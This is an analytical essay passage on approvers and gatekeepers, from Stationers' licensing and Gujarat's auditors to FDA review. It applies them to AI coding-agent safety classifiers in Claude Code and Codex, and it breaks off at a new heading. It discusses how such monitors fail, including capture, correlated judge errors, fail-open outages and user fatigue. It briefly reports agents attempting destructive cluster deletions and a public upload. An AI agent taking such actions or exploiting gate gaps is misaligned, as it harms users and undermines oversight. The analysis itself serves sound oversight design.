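The Stationers' Company, the London guild that kept the register of books and searched for unlicensed ones, also profited from press licensing. According to Primary Sources on Copyright, the Licensing Act of 1662 confirmed the rights of people who had registered works with the Company or held royal printing privileges. The Company was therefore helping to enforce rules that protected its own members from competition.

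The philosopher John Locke had to buy the Company's books. When Parliament was renewing the Act in 1693, he urged his friend Edward Clarke, a member of Parliament, to look after book buyers as well as booksellers. In 1694 he wrote a critical memorandum, which Deazley (2008) describes in detail in *Commentary on Locke's Second Treatise on Government (1690)*. Locke mentioned the liberty to print, but he aimed most of his anger at the "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers". He complained that its monopoly over the classical authors gave scholars badly printed books at excessive prices. He thought it absurd that anyone living could own the works of writers who had died before printing was invented, and suggested that rights in a book should end 50 or 70 years after its first printing or its author's death.

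Clarke then reported the reasons that the House of Commons adopted on 17 April 1695 for refusing to renew the Act. There were 18, and by a rough count 12 of them concerned trade and property. For example:

- The Company could block the printing of "innocent and useful Books", or enter other people's work in the register as its own.
- Someone from the Company had to be present when customs officers opened imported books. The Act set no deadline for this, so the Company could wait until the importer was ruined or the books had rotted.
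- Booksellers outside the Company needed a bishop's licence to sell even harmless books, while the Company's own freemen did not.

The Commons' first and most telling reason was that the Act's stated purpose was to prevent seditious books, but it set no penalty for them and left offenders to the ordinary courts. The Commons added that it set heavy penalties for matters in which neither church nor state had any interest. If that is accurate, the Act's penalties protected the trade much better than the government.

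Only two of the reasons came close to a defence of liberty. One was that royal messengers could search anyone's house by day or night on suspicion of holding unlicensed books. The other was that the Act banned "offensive" books without defining the term, so books against Catholicism would have counted as offensive if the Catholic James II had kept his throne. The second reason is also partly about capture, because an undefined standard can serve whoever appoints the licenser.

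These documents argue only one side. Deazley finds striking parallels between Locke's memorandum and the Commons' reasons, so they are closer to one complaint than to two independent ones. They are good evidence of what the Act allowed the Company to do, but weaker evidence of how often the Company did it. The Company also had its own interest in the arrangement from the start, because the Crown had offered the guild control of its trade in return for help in watching the press.

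The Company's response to another bill suggests that it cared little about licensing for its own sake. In March 1695, the month before the Commons gave their reasons, a committee led by Clarke presented a milder bill, which would have kept approval before printing for books on divinity, law, history and affairs of state. The bill did not protect property in books, so it offered the Company no monopoly. The Company had helped to run the old licensing system, but it helped to defeat this bill, petitioning that its members would be "utterly ruined". Deazley considers the missing protection the main reason the bill failed.

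### Dentists against teeth whiteners

Like the Company, modern professional licensing boards give members of a trade power over their competitors. In the 2000s, people without a dental licence began whitening teeth in North Carolina for less than dentists charged. The state's Board of Dental Examiners decided who could practise dentistry. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners*, the board had six dentists, one dental hygienist and one consumer.

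Dentists complained to the board about the whiteners. The board sent at least 47 letters telling whiteners and their suppliers to stop, according to Horty Springer's *N.C. State Bd. of Dental Exam’rs v. F.T.C. (Summary)*. In the letters, it warned that practising dentistry without a licence is a crime, and the whiteners stopped, as DePaul College of Law's *Case Brief N C State Bd Of Dental Examrs v FTC* recounts. In 2010 the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition authority, charged the board with making whitening more expensive and harder to get.

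The board replied that, as a state agency, it was immune from competition law. In 2015 the Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. ABA Journal's *SCOTUS smiles on nondentist teeth whiteners, allows antitrust action against dentistry board* reports that a board controlled by people active in the occupation it regulates is immune only if the state has clearly adopted the restriction as its own policy and actively supervises how the board applies it. North Carolina's law didn't say whether whitening teeth counted as dentistry.

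According to the Court's opinion, most of the dentists' complaints were about low prices and few were about harm to customers, and eight of the ten people who served on the board in the relevant period earned substantial fees from whitening. A board could still honestly worry about amateurs putting bleach in people's mouths, but these facts come close to the evidence Carpenter and Moss asked for because they connect the industry's pressure to the board's action.

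Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that an industry can capture an agency in many ways, so it made little sense to look only at whether the board's members were active in the market. He was right that the Court's test would miss a board of outsiders who got all their information from dentists, but the test is still better than none because it catches the most obvious form of capture.

North Carolina's board may not be unusual. The law professor Rebecca Haw Allensworth attended hundreds of hours of board meetings and interviewed more than 180 people involved in regulating 28 professions, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn't Work*. In *The Licensing Racket* (2025), she concludes that boards shield insiders from competition and overlook unethical behaviour by licence holders. The United States has more than 1,500 such boards, and most of their members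 are volunteers from the professions they regulate.

Strict entry rules and lenient discipline make more sense as a way to protect licence holders than to protect the public, because strict entry rules keep out future competitors and lenient discipline protects existing licence holders from punishment. But leniency also has a more innocent explanation, since Allensworth found that boards often lack the resources to investigate even when they want to. Attending hundreds of hours of meetings can reveal how boards favour insiders, but not how lenient they would still be if they had enough investigators.

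### Auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed how approvers would have behaved under different incentives, which court cases and interviews can't show. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditors faced strict rules on paper. They had to be recertified every two years, could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

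The rules didn't work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost up to 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, a randomly chosen half of them worked under a different system:

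- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of the plant.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits and measured a random fifth of the readings again.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

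Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. The clearest contrast was in the dust from boiler chimneys. The table gives the share of readings that fell just under the legal limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it:

| | Auditors' readings | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays | 73% | 19% |
| Random auditor, central pay, re-checks | 39% | 14% |

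Under the old system, auditors reported 7 percent of dust readings as over the limit, while re-checks found that 59 percent were over. Across all pollutants, the old auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could check whether the new system had simply attracted more honest auditors. The same firms reported more pollution under the new rules. They evidently knew how to measure it, so the false reports under the old system were not honest errors.

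Plants under the new system also polluted less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures the typical spread of the readings). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, which fits the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for extreme polluters. The average depends partly on a few very high readings, since capping the top 1 percent roughly halves the effect. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

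Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the re-checks. But reported pollution jumped just when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The results come from one industry-heavy state over two years, and roughly three plants in ten filed no audit in a given year. They are still unusually good evidence that changing who chooses, pays and checks an approver can change what it approves.

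### When the seller owns the gate

The companies that sell Claude Code and Codex also build the gates, set their thresholds and decide which test results to publish, so each company is both the plant and the auditor in the Gujarat comparison.

Anthropic also sets the price of the classifier's checks. In August it stopped charging most individual and team subscribers for the computing that the classifier uses, which removes one reason for users to turn the gate off. But Anthropic now pays for their checks, while their satisfaction depends mainly on how much work the agent finishes. Anthropic would therefore benefit financially from a lighter gate, which would use less computing and let the agent finish more work.

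The seller also chooses the standard of comparison. Anthropic set out to test whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. That standard is low, though fair, since most users do click through. It also gets easier to meet as a session goes on, because paid testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. A company buying the product for its production servers would want a comparison with a careful engineer.

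Relying on user complaints can make a gate too lenient even if everyone at the company is honest, because users notice needless refusals more readily than wrong approvals. For example, Claude Code's classifier has a slower second look, which releases many harmless actions and a few dangerous ones. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second look is worth adding only if a missed dangerous action does less harm than about 780 needless refusals. If it actually does as much harm as 1,000, the company should leave the second look out. But if users notice and report only half of the missed actions, the harm appears to equal 500 refusals, and the company adds the second look. The gate is then more lenient than it should be, although nobody decided to favour the company over its users, and it will stay that way as long as the company relies on complaints.

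There is also evidence against a bias towards convenience. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own standing permissions for shell commands, many broad enough to let almost anything run. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules so that the commands still go to the classifier. A company that only wanted to avoid annoying its users would be unlikely to do this. The errors Ji and colleagues found on ambiguous tasks don't look much like capture either, because they went in both directions.

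A more direct test would use pairs of commands that carry the same risk but affect the seller differently. One command might upload a customer's logs to the seller's own cloud service and the other to a rival's. If the gate approved uploads to the seller's service more often over many pairs, and the user had expressed no preference, the difference would be hard to explain as honest error.

### Judges that overrate related models

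A gate can also favour its maker's models without anyone intending it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* tested this by using one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for marking other models. The judge gives credit whenever another model's answer matches its own, so it makes two kinds of marking error. It rewards mistakes that it shares, and it penalises correct answers to questions that it got wrong itself. The amount by which it overrates a model is therefore

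P(both wrong, with the same answer) − P(judge wrong, model right)

Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and marks another model's answer correct only when it matches its own. A weaker model answers 60 correctly, including five that the judge got wrong, and shares nine of the judge's wrong answers. The judge marks 64 of its answers correct, four too many. A stronger model answers 90 correctly, including 12 that the judge got wrong, and shares five of the judge's wrong answers. The judge marks 83 of its answers correct, seven too few.

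The study found that the judges it tested overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones, and tended to be most generous to weaker models from their own provider. However, accuracy has a larger influence than having the same provider. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs from the same company gave the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, while an ordinary rise in the accuracy of just one of the two models was associated with an increase of more than 5 points.

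This matters for a gatekeeper that is weaker than the model it oversees, as a cheap classifier may well be. Such a gatekeeper would underrate the agent overall, so it can refuse too many good actions and still miss a large share of the bad ones. In the example, the judge accepts five of the stronger model's ten mistakes but only nine of the weaker model's 40. The study tested judges on exam answers, not commands, so it can't show how large the effect is in a coding agent. Developers could measure it by having the same gate review dangerous actions proposed by their own models and by other companies' models.

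### Do sellers lose when the gate fails?

The best reply to these worries is that a company that works behind its own gate has a strong reason to make it work, because the company suffers when the gate lets through a disaster. Anthropic uses auto mode for all of its own work in Claude Code, and reports three incidents in which the gate protected the company. In one, the agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. In another, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.

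Reputation should also make sellers careful, though less so about small or hidden failures than about spectacular ones. Langenbucher explains the standard theory, in which an auditor with many clients has more to lose from helping one of them cheat than it could gain. The theory fails when the market can't observe the auditor's mistakes, or when enthusiasm for an industry makes investors careless. Both conditions are plausible for coding agents. Many people will hear about a deleted production database, but hardly anybody will hear about a password that the agent copied into the wrong file and no thief ever found.

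Some sellers have also given outside evaluators access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to examiners who work inside banks. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

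The arrangements have already produced criticism that the company would probably not have written itself. In November METR reported that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much its AI research was speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) noted that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore can't check much of the basis for METR's conclusion. The assessment covered the pace of research, so it doesn't establish that anyone has independently checked the gate in Claude Code.

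METR and the other assessors are chosen by the companies they assess and work by agreement with them, whereas a bank examiner answers to a government that can penalise the bank. There are also few assessors to choose from. Apollo Research, for instance, tested Claude Code's gate for Anthropic and is now one of OpenAI's assessors. Having several clients makes an assessor less dependent on any one of them, but there are so few leading developers that losing even one would hurt the assessor.

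### Why not make the gatekeeper pay?

Strict liability would make a gatekeeper pay for harm it failed to prevent, even if it had been careful. Supporters like it because courts wouldn't have to decide how much care was reasonable. Langenbucher argues that it would work badly for firms that certify AI systems. Experts still dispute what makes an AI system "fair" or "explainable", whereas accountants largely agree on what "going concern" means. Nobody could predict which certificates a court would fault, so insurance would be expensive and nervous certifiers would demand needless precautions. A certifier also usually sees only part of a system and answers a narrow question about it, but the public may read the certificate as approval of the whole product.

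Even ordinary liability is unpredictable. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone, and the German certifier TÜV Rheinland failed to notice. Victims argued that the certifier should have made surprise inspections and checked PIP's invoices. German courts cleared TÜV Rheinland, but French courts held it liable for the same conduct under the same European directive.

These arguments are much weaker against a company that sells both the agent and its gate. Such a company can inspect and change either model, so no outsider is better placed to prevent the harm. As Langenbucher notes, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive already treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers and covers the loss of data. But the directive excludes data used for professional purposes, so a business whose agent deleted its production database would have to rely on its contract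 or on national law.

For outside certifiers, Langenbucher prefers transparency and governance, meaning that they would publish their methods along with short certificates or scores and have to meet accreditation and independence requirements. Publishing methods would help, especially because new firms have little reputation to lose and may find it rational to attract clients by being lenient. Accreditation alone looks less promising. Gujarat's auditors were already certified, faced limits on repeat work and could be disqualified, yet they reported about 29 percent of readings falsely when the plants chose and paid them. Under the EU's AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems may certify themselves, and those that want an outside body can generally choose it.

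Random re-checks would be the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy for AI gates, because the software can record every decision. They would need adapting, though, since dangerous commands are much rarer than over-limit readings were in Gujarat. More than 40 percent of the readings there were over the limit, so re-checking a fifth of them exposed false reports quickly. In the earlier example of 100,000 actions, the gate approves about 99,500, including 17 dangerous ones. Re-checking a random fifth of those approvals would take nearly 20,000 reviews and find about three dangerous actions.

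A more efficient audit would concentrate on the roughly 8,100 actions that the fast filter flagged and the slower stage released, which include about ten of the 17 dangerous actions. Re-checking a fifth of those 8,100 would take about 1,600 reviews and find two dangerous actions. An outside body, not the seller, would have to draw the sample, and customers would have to let it see their commands. The remaining seven dangerous actions passed the filter without a flag, so the outside body would also need to plant dangerous commands of its own to measure how often that happens.

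## Bottlenecks: when the approver cannot keep up

An honest approver can still fail if it has too much to read. Its capacity is the number of cases it can review properly in a given time. Long delays begin before the average workload exceeds that capacity, because cases arrive unevenly.

Suppose a gate can complete *m* reviews a minute and receives *a* cases a minute, on average. The simplest queue model assumes that cases arrive at random, that one reviewer takes them in order, and that most reviews are short but a few are long (an exponential distribution). The average time between a case's arrival and the decision is then

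1 / (*m* − *a*) minutes

If the gate can complete ten reviews a minute, an output spends an average of one minute there when nine arrive per minute, and ten minutes when 9.9 arrive. So a 10 percent increase in work makes the delay ten times as long. The review itself takes an average of six seconds in both cases, and the rest of the time is spent waiting.

To derive the formula, let *p*(*n*) be the share of time that *n* cases are waiting or under review. Over a long period, the number of cases must rise from *n* to *n* + 1 as often as it falls back, so *a* × *p*(*n*) = *m* × *p*(*n* + 1). Each number of cases is therefore *a*/*m* times as common as the number below it, which gives an average of *a*/(*m* − *a*) cases. Dividing by *a*, the number of cases that arrive each minute, gives the average time each case stays, 1/(*m* − *a*) minutes. If the approver can review ten cases a minute, the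 average number in the system is nine when nine arrive each minute and 99 when 9.9 arrive.

Delays grow sharply as arrivals approach the reviewer's capacity because the reviewer can't save idle time for the next rush. A reviewer that averages six seconds a case can handle 10 a minute. At nine arrivals a minute, it has 10 percent of its time free to clear a backlog, and at 9.9 it has only 1 percent. If cases arrived at perfectly regular intervals and each took exactly six seconds, no case would wait at either rate. If 11 arrived every minute, the backlog would grow by about 60 cases an hour for as long as the rush lasted.

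### What an overloaded approver does

An approver who receives 9.9 cases a minute can let everyone wait, but there are quicker ways to deal with the queue:

| Response | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| Let the queue build up | 10 minutes |
| Spend five seconds on each case instead of six | 29 seconds |
| Exempt half the cases from review | 12 seconds for the rest |
| Add a second reviewer who shares the queue | 8 seconds |

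Reading less carefully lets more mistakes through, but it is tempting because saving one second per case removes more than nine minutes of waiting. Exempting a class of cases from review does little harm if the class really is safe. A second reviewer shortens the queue without making any review less careful, but someone has to find and pay that reviewer.

An approver can also let outputs through unchecked, for example by approving any it hasn't reached by a deadline. This limits the delay, but the approver then checks the smallest share of outputs when the most are waiting.

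### Milton on the licenser's workload

After the Star Chamber was abolished in 1641, Parliament took over press censorship and appointed a board of twenty licensers (Jebb, *Milton and Freedom of Speech*, 1918). Parliament tightened the rules with a new order in June 1643, which John Milton opposed in his pamphlet *Areopagitica* (1644). The pamphlet is best known as a defence of free speech, but it also contains an early analysis of bottlenecks.

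Milton pointed out that good writers keep improving a book while it is being printed, perhaps a dozen times. The printer did not dare depart from the approved copy, so the author had to "trudge to his leave-giver" for each insertion. The same man had to approve it as before, and he might be out or busy. Meanwhile, either the press stood still, at the printer's expense, or the author gave up the improvement and published a worse book.

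If each visit to the licenser took three days, a dozen insertions would delay the book by 36 days, even if the licenser needed only a few minutes to read each one. A gate can therefore badly slow work that needs many approvals in sequence, even without a long queue. Some of the damage would also go unrecorded, because a licenser's records would include refusals but not the improvements that authors never submitted.

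Milton also doubted that capable people would keep doing the job. He thought a licenser had to be "studious, learned, and judicious", because his mistakes could suppress good books. But such a person would hate to spend his life reading books he hadn't chosen, in barely legible handwriting. Milton thought the current licensers were already tired of the work, judging by their excuses to people who kept coming back for a licence. He expected their successors to be ignorant and careless, or in it for the money. If he was right, hiring more licensers would speed up decisions but make them worse.

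He also expected the work to grow. To achieve its aim, Parliament would have to list the scandalous books already in circulation, hold imported books until someone had read them, and have officials cut the harmful passages out of useful ones.

Milton was arguing for the order's repeal, and he gave no figures for delays or mistakes. His point about successive approvals still holds, because it assumes only that the licenser is slow and that authors sometimes want to revise approved work. His prediction about recruitment is less certain, because able people sometimes take such jobs.

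### Thalidomide and the delay that worked

Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and doctor, joined the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1960. A month later she received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative often prescribed for morning sickness and already available in about two dozen countries. According to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*, a drug was then approved automatically if nobody objected within 60 days. A drug could therefore be approved because its examiner had fallen behind.

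Kelsey found the evidence inadequate. Thalidomide made people sleepy but didn't put animals to sleep even in huge doses, so she suspected that different bodies processed it differently. Her earlier research had also shown that drugs could affect pregnant rabbits and their fetuses differently from other rabbits. But as Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* explains, she would have had to prove the drug unsafe to refuse it outright, and she didn't have the data.

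Kelsey could, however, declare the application incomplete. The company then had to resubmit it with more data, and the 60 days started again. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) describes how the manufacturer, Merrell, visited her office and phoned constantly, while every 60 days she politely asked for more data. In late 1961 doctors in Germany linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

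Some delay, then, is part of reviewing properly. A backlog might also have kept thalidomide off the American market for 18 months, but it would have held up good drugs for just as long. Kelsey's requests delayed this application because its evidence was weak, and the delay also allowed time for new evidence to appear abroad. Similarly, an AI approver may prevent a mistake by spending ten seconds finding out who owns the files before it allows a deletion, but leaving the request in a queue for ten minutes doesn't improve the decision.

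### Drug lag and review deadlines

Thalidomide led Congress to tighten drug law in 1962. Manufacturers now had to show that a drug worked as well as that it was safe, and the FDA had to approve it explicitly, whereas before a drug could go on sale if the agency did not object. By the 1970s critics complained of a "drug lag", in which useful medicines reached American patients years after British ones. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had more than halved the number of new drugs. Its defenders replied that new drugs had become scarcer in other countries too.

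The argument was hard to settle because the harm from approving a bad drug is easier to see than the harm from delaying a good one. Doctors can identify a patient whom a bad drug has injured, but nobody can tell which patients an earlier approval would have saved. Drug regulators therefore have a reason to approve drugs too slowly.

In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies, and in return the agency agreed to deadlines for its reviews. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that a 1997 revision shortened the standard deadline to ten months and kept a six-month deadline for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The fees could pay for more reviewers, but the deadlines only put pressure on existing reviewers to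 finish on time.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested whether that pressure did harm in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). They compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. A drug counted as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the strongest warning a label can carry. The FDA found mistakes in the data, and Carpenter published corrected figures, which KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* summarises:

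| | Drugs | Severe safety problems, corrected | As first published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved shortly before a deadline | 88 | 15% | 14% |
| Approved at other times | 226 | 5% | 3% |

The corrected percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. With so few drugs, a 95 percent confidence interval for the ten-point gap is roughly 2 to 18 points.

Hurried reviewing would explain the gap, but difficult cases might too. A drug that raises awkward questions is likely to take all the available review time, and it may turn out to be riskier however carefully reviewers read the file. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli made a similar objection to a 2012 follow-up study by Carpenter and other colleagues, arguing that it left out obvious confounding variables and contained data errors. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the agency was partly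 defending itself, but the objection is reasonable. The evidence that deadlines caused harm is suggestive rather than strong.

The remedy proposed by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn still makes sense. Psychiatric Times quotes their view that "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines" would keep reviews as efficient without the added risk. The queue example also supports adding staff, since a second reviewer shortened the delay more than hurrying did and left the time for each review unchanged.

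### People as the first bottleneck for coding agents

When coding agents asked for approval by default, their requests queued for the user, and an agent that needed permission at midnight waited until morning. Writing for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) says that human oversight "becomes the bottleneck" once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

Like other overloaded approvers, many users coped by exempting whole classes of actions. Anthropic reports that in June 2026 the share of Claude Code's command-line users with their own standing permissions for shell commands was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of staff let the agent run any command beginning with "python" without approval, which covers almost anything a program can do.

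Others kept approving by hand but paid little attention, as Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers suggests. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the test was whether they would refuse a planted dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused it, and the rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands, regardless of session length.

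The fall in the detection rate from 17 to 5 percent looks like fatigue, though part of it may have occurred because testers who approved everything quickly reached 50 requests more often than careful ones. But fatigue can't be the main problem, since testers missed about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Shorter sessions or regular breaks would therefore not have made them good approvers.

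The experiment has limits. The testers had no files of their own at risk, although knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. The commands were clearly dangerous, so auto mode's 89 percent doesn't apply to ambiguous requests like those that Ji and colleagues used. Anthropic was also studying its own product. Even so, these problems would have to be very large to reverse such a wide gap.

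### Fewer, bigger decisions

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission requests but only 61 percent of plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do before it starts. Most permission requests may be harmless, so the 97 percent approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. They evidently don't approve everything automatically, since they reject plans 13 times as often as permission requests.

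Users also reject plans because they want a different design, so a rejection doesn't necessarily mean a danger was avoided. But reviewing a plan is a better use of a person's attention than answering permission requests. A plan arrives once, in ordinary language, and settles many later actions, while a permission request may concern a single line of code and arrive in the middle of other work. However, the agent may not follow the plan. In Claude Code, a user can approve a plan and start auto mode with the same choice, so the person judges the aim and the classifier checks the individual commands. This division of labour seems sensible because each does the part it is better at.

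Some engineers also save their attention for the riskiest work. According to Vorwerck, Kai Zhou of the self-driving company Nuro runs three or four sessions at once in auto mode but approves actions himself when the agent reviews a colleague's code. Chad Kunsman of the software company Gusto checks every action by hand when the agent works on production infrastructure. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they aren't typical users. Still, their approach fits the queue example, since someone who receives a tenth as many requests has time to read them.

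The flagged sessions from real use are consistent with the experiment, although users chose their own mode. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto-mode sessions. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database, and auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

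### What limits a model's reviewing

A company can add copies of a gatekeeper model far more easily than Parliament could find learned licensers. According to Vorwerck, Claude Code now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. But a model's reviews still take computing power and time.

When Claude Code sends its own classifier requests, each one includes part of the conversation along with the proposed action. If that part keeps growing, ten times as many checks would mean nearly a hundred times as much text for the classifier to read, before any savings from reusing earlier computation. Anthropic counts these requests towards usage on Enterprise plans and accounts that pay for the model directly, but sessions in which its servers do the review have no separate requests to count. One Codex customer asked on OpenAI's forum, in *What triggers codex-auto-review,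 why is its usage so high*, why the reviewer ran so often and whether its work counted against paid usage.

A single conversation can also become too long for the classifier to read. Depending on the session, Claude Code then either asks the user about the action or refuses it and tries to shorten the conversation. Shortening it lets the classifier work again but may remove a message in which the user ruled something out.

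Checks also add delay, because the agent usually has to wait for each answer. If a check took half a second, 1,000 checks would add about eight minutes. That hardly matters in an overnight session, but it would annoy someone waiting for a quick fix. Changes made after approval cause further delay. Users can attach small programs, called hooks, that alter a command before it runs. If a hook alters a command after Anthropic's server has reviewed it, Claude Code can refuse to run it, because the review covered a different version. The agent then has to submit the command again, as Milton's authors had to do with late insertions, though resubmitting a command is much quicker.

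The best way to reduce this load is to send the gate fewer harmless actions. OpenAI advises Codex users who see too many reviews to widen the sandbox slightly, for example by adding one folder the agent regularly needs, rather than train the reviewer to approve routine requests. It also recommends exempting specific commands, such as the one that runs a project's tests, instead of everything that starts with "python". These narrow exemptions reduce the gate's work without giving up much protection.

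### Cases that still go to people

Escalating even a small share of actions to people can overload them if there are enough agents. In OpenAI's illustrative breakdown, three actions in 10,000 ended with the agent stopping to ask the user. A company with 100 agents, each taking 10,000 actions a day, would get 300 such questions a day. If each took five minutes to answer properly, answering them all would take 25 hours a day, which is more than three people could do working full time.

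That is still far better than the 72,000 requests a day the same agents would generate under manual approval. But the remaining requests are likely to be harder, because the gate has already handled the easy ones. Each of the three people would also face about 100 a day, and Anthropic's testers were missing nearly everything after 50. People might stay more alert if a larger share of the requests were dangerous. A company could test this by planting dangerous requests among the real ones.

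An escalated case also needs a default for when nobody answers, and refusal is the better default for an action that nobody can undo. If Claude Code recognises a command in auto mode that would delete something critical, such as the user's entire home directory, it asks the user in the terminal and waits two minutes for an answer. If none comes, it refuses the command and tells the agent what to do instead, so that the rest of the work can continue. After three such prompts expire, it refuses further commands of this kind immediately until the user sends a new message. The FDA had the opposite default in 1960, when its silence meant approval.

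### When the gate is unavailable

During an outage, a gate can't review anything, so its designers have to choose whether unreviewed actions run or stop. Claude Code stops them. Anthropic's error reference for the product lists causes of failed reviews such as an overloaded server, a usage limit, a timeout and a lost connection. In each case the action doesn't run, and the agent usually tries again. Work that needs no review, such as reading files, can continue. When Anthropic's server handles the review, ten responses in a row without a verdict generally end the agent's turn.

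If a gate lets actions run unreviewed during outages, an attacker could avoid review by overloading the gate or waiting for it to fail. The average miss rate can understate this risk. Suppose a gate misses 17 percent of dangerous actions and is unavailable 1 percent of the time. Letting everything run during outages would raise the overall miss rate to only 17.8 percent, assuming that dangerous actions are no more common during outages than at other times.

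When a gate stops any action it cannot check, a minor fault can block a great deal of harmless work. In older versions of Claude Code, an expired login could make every request to the classifier fail, and auto mode then refused every action that needed checking until the login was renewed. Claude Code now renews the login and tries again. A shared gate can also fail for many users at once, whereas if one of Parliament's twenty licensers had fallen ill, the others could have carried on.

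The rule that work stops has one exception. When a subagent has finished a job and the classifier can't review it, the main agent still receives the subagent's report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. This is reasonable because the classifier is acting as a monitor here, and the subagent's individual actions have already been through the usual checks.

OpenAI's Codex runs an action only if the reviewer approves it, which implies that the action doesn't run if the review times out. Codex reports timeouts separately from refusals and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. Similarly, when a separate safety filter blocks the classifier's request, Claude Code doesn't count the result towards the limit on repeated refusals. An agent that mistook a failed review for a refusal might abandon a good plan because of a network fault. If an outage lasts,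 Claude Code users can leave auto mode and approve actions themselves, which makes them the bottleneck again.

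## Standards that stop moving

A rule has ossified when it outlasts the knowledge or conditions behind it, and extra reviewers or faster models don't help with that. Suppose a company forbids its coding agents to delete anything from the production database because nobody could restore the data. The rule is strict but justified. If nobody can restore the data ten years later, the rule is stable, and its age is no reason to change it. But if the company starts keeping hourly backups and nobody reconsiders the rule, it has ossified.

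A lenient rule can also become outdated. Organisations can tell Claude Code's classifier which code repositories, storage and web domains they trust, so that it stops blocking routine work. If a company lists a domain and later lets the registration lapse, a stranger can buy it, and the classifier may go on treating uploads to it as internal.

### Why refusing is safe for the approver

People blame an approver for the harmful things it lets through and seldom for the good things it refuses. Let *p* be the probability that a piece of work is harmful, *A* the blame for approving it if it is, and *R* the blame for refusing it if it isn't. An approver who wants to avoid blame refuses when *pA* is greater than (1 − *p*)*R*, which means when

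*p* > *R* / (*A* + *R*)

If an approver is blamed 99 times as much for a harmful approval as for a needless refusal, it refuses any output with more than a 1 percent chance of harm. But if a harmful approval does only nine times as much damage as a needless refusal, the right limit is 10 percent, and the approver wrongly refuses outputs with a 1 to 10 percent chance of harm.

Approvers stay too strict even after the facts change, because refused work leaves no evidence that the refusal was wrong. Suppose a medical board forbids a new operation because it believes the operation kills 5 percent of patients. Better instruments then cut the true risk to 0.5 percent. Nobody under the board's authority performs the operation, so no local figures can correct the old estimate. Accidents prompt people to tighten a rule that is too lenient, but nothing comparable prompts them to loosen one that is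 too strict.

Following precedent is also safer for the approver, who can point to the existing rule if something goes wrong but would have to defend an exception personally.

Evidence can still come from places with a different approver, as when American drug regulators learned from Germany that thalidomide caused birth defects. An outdated rule is therefore likely to last longest where everyone who might have tried an alternative is under the same approver.

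### The Settele affair

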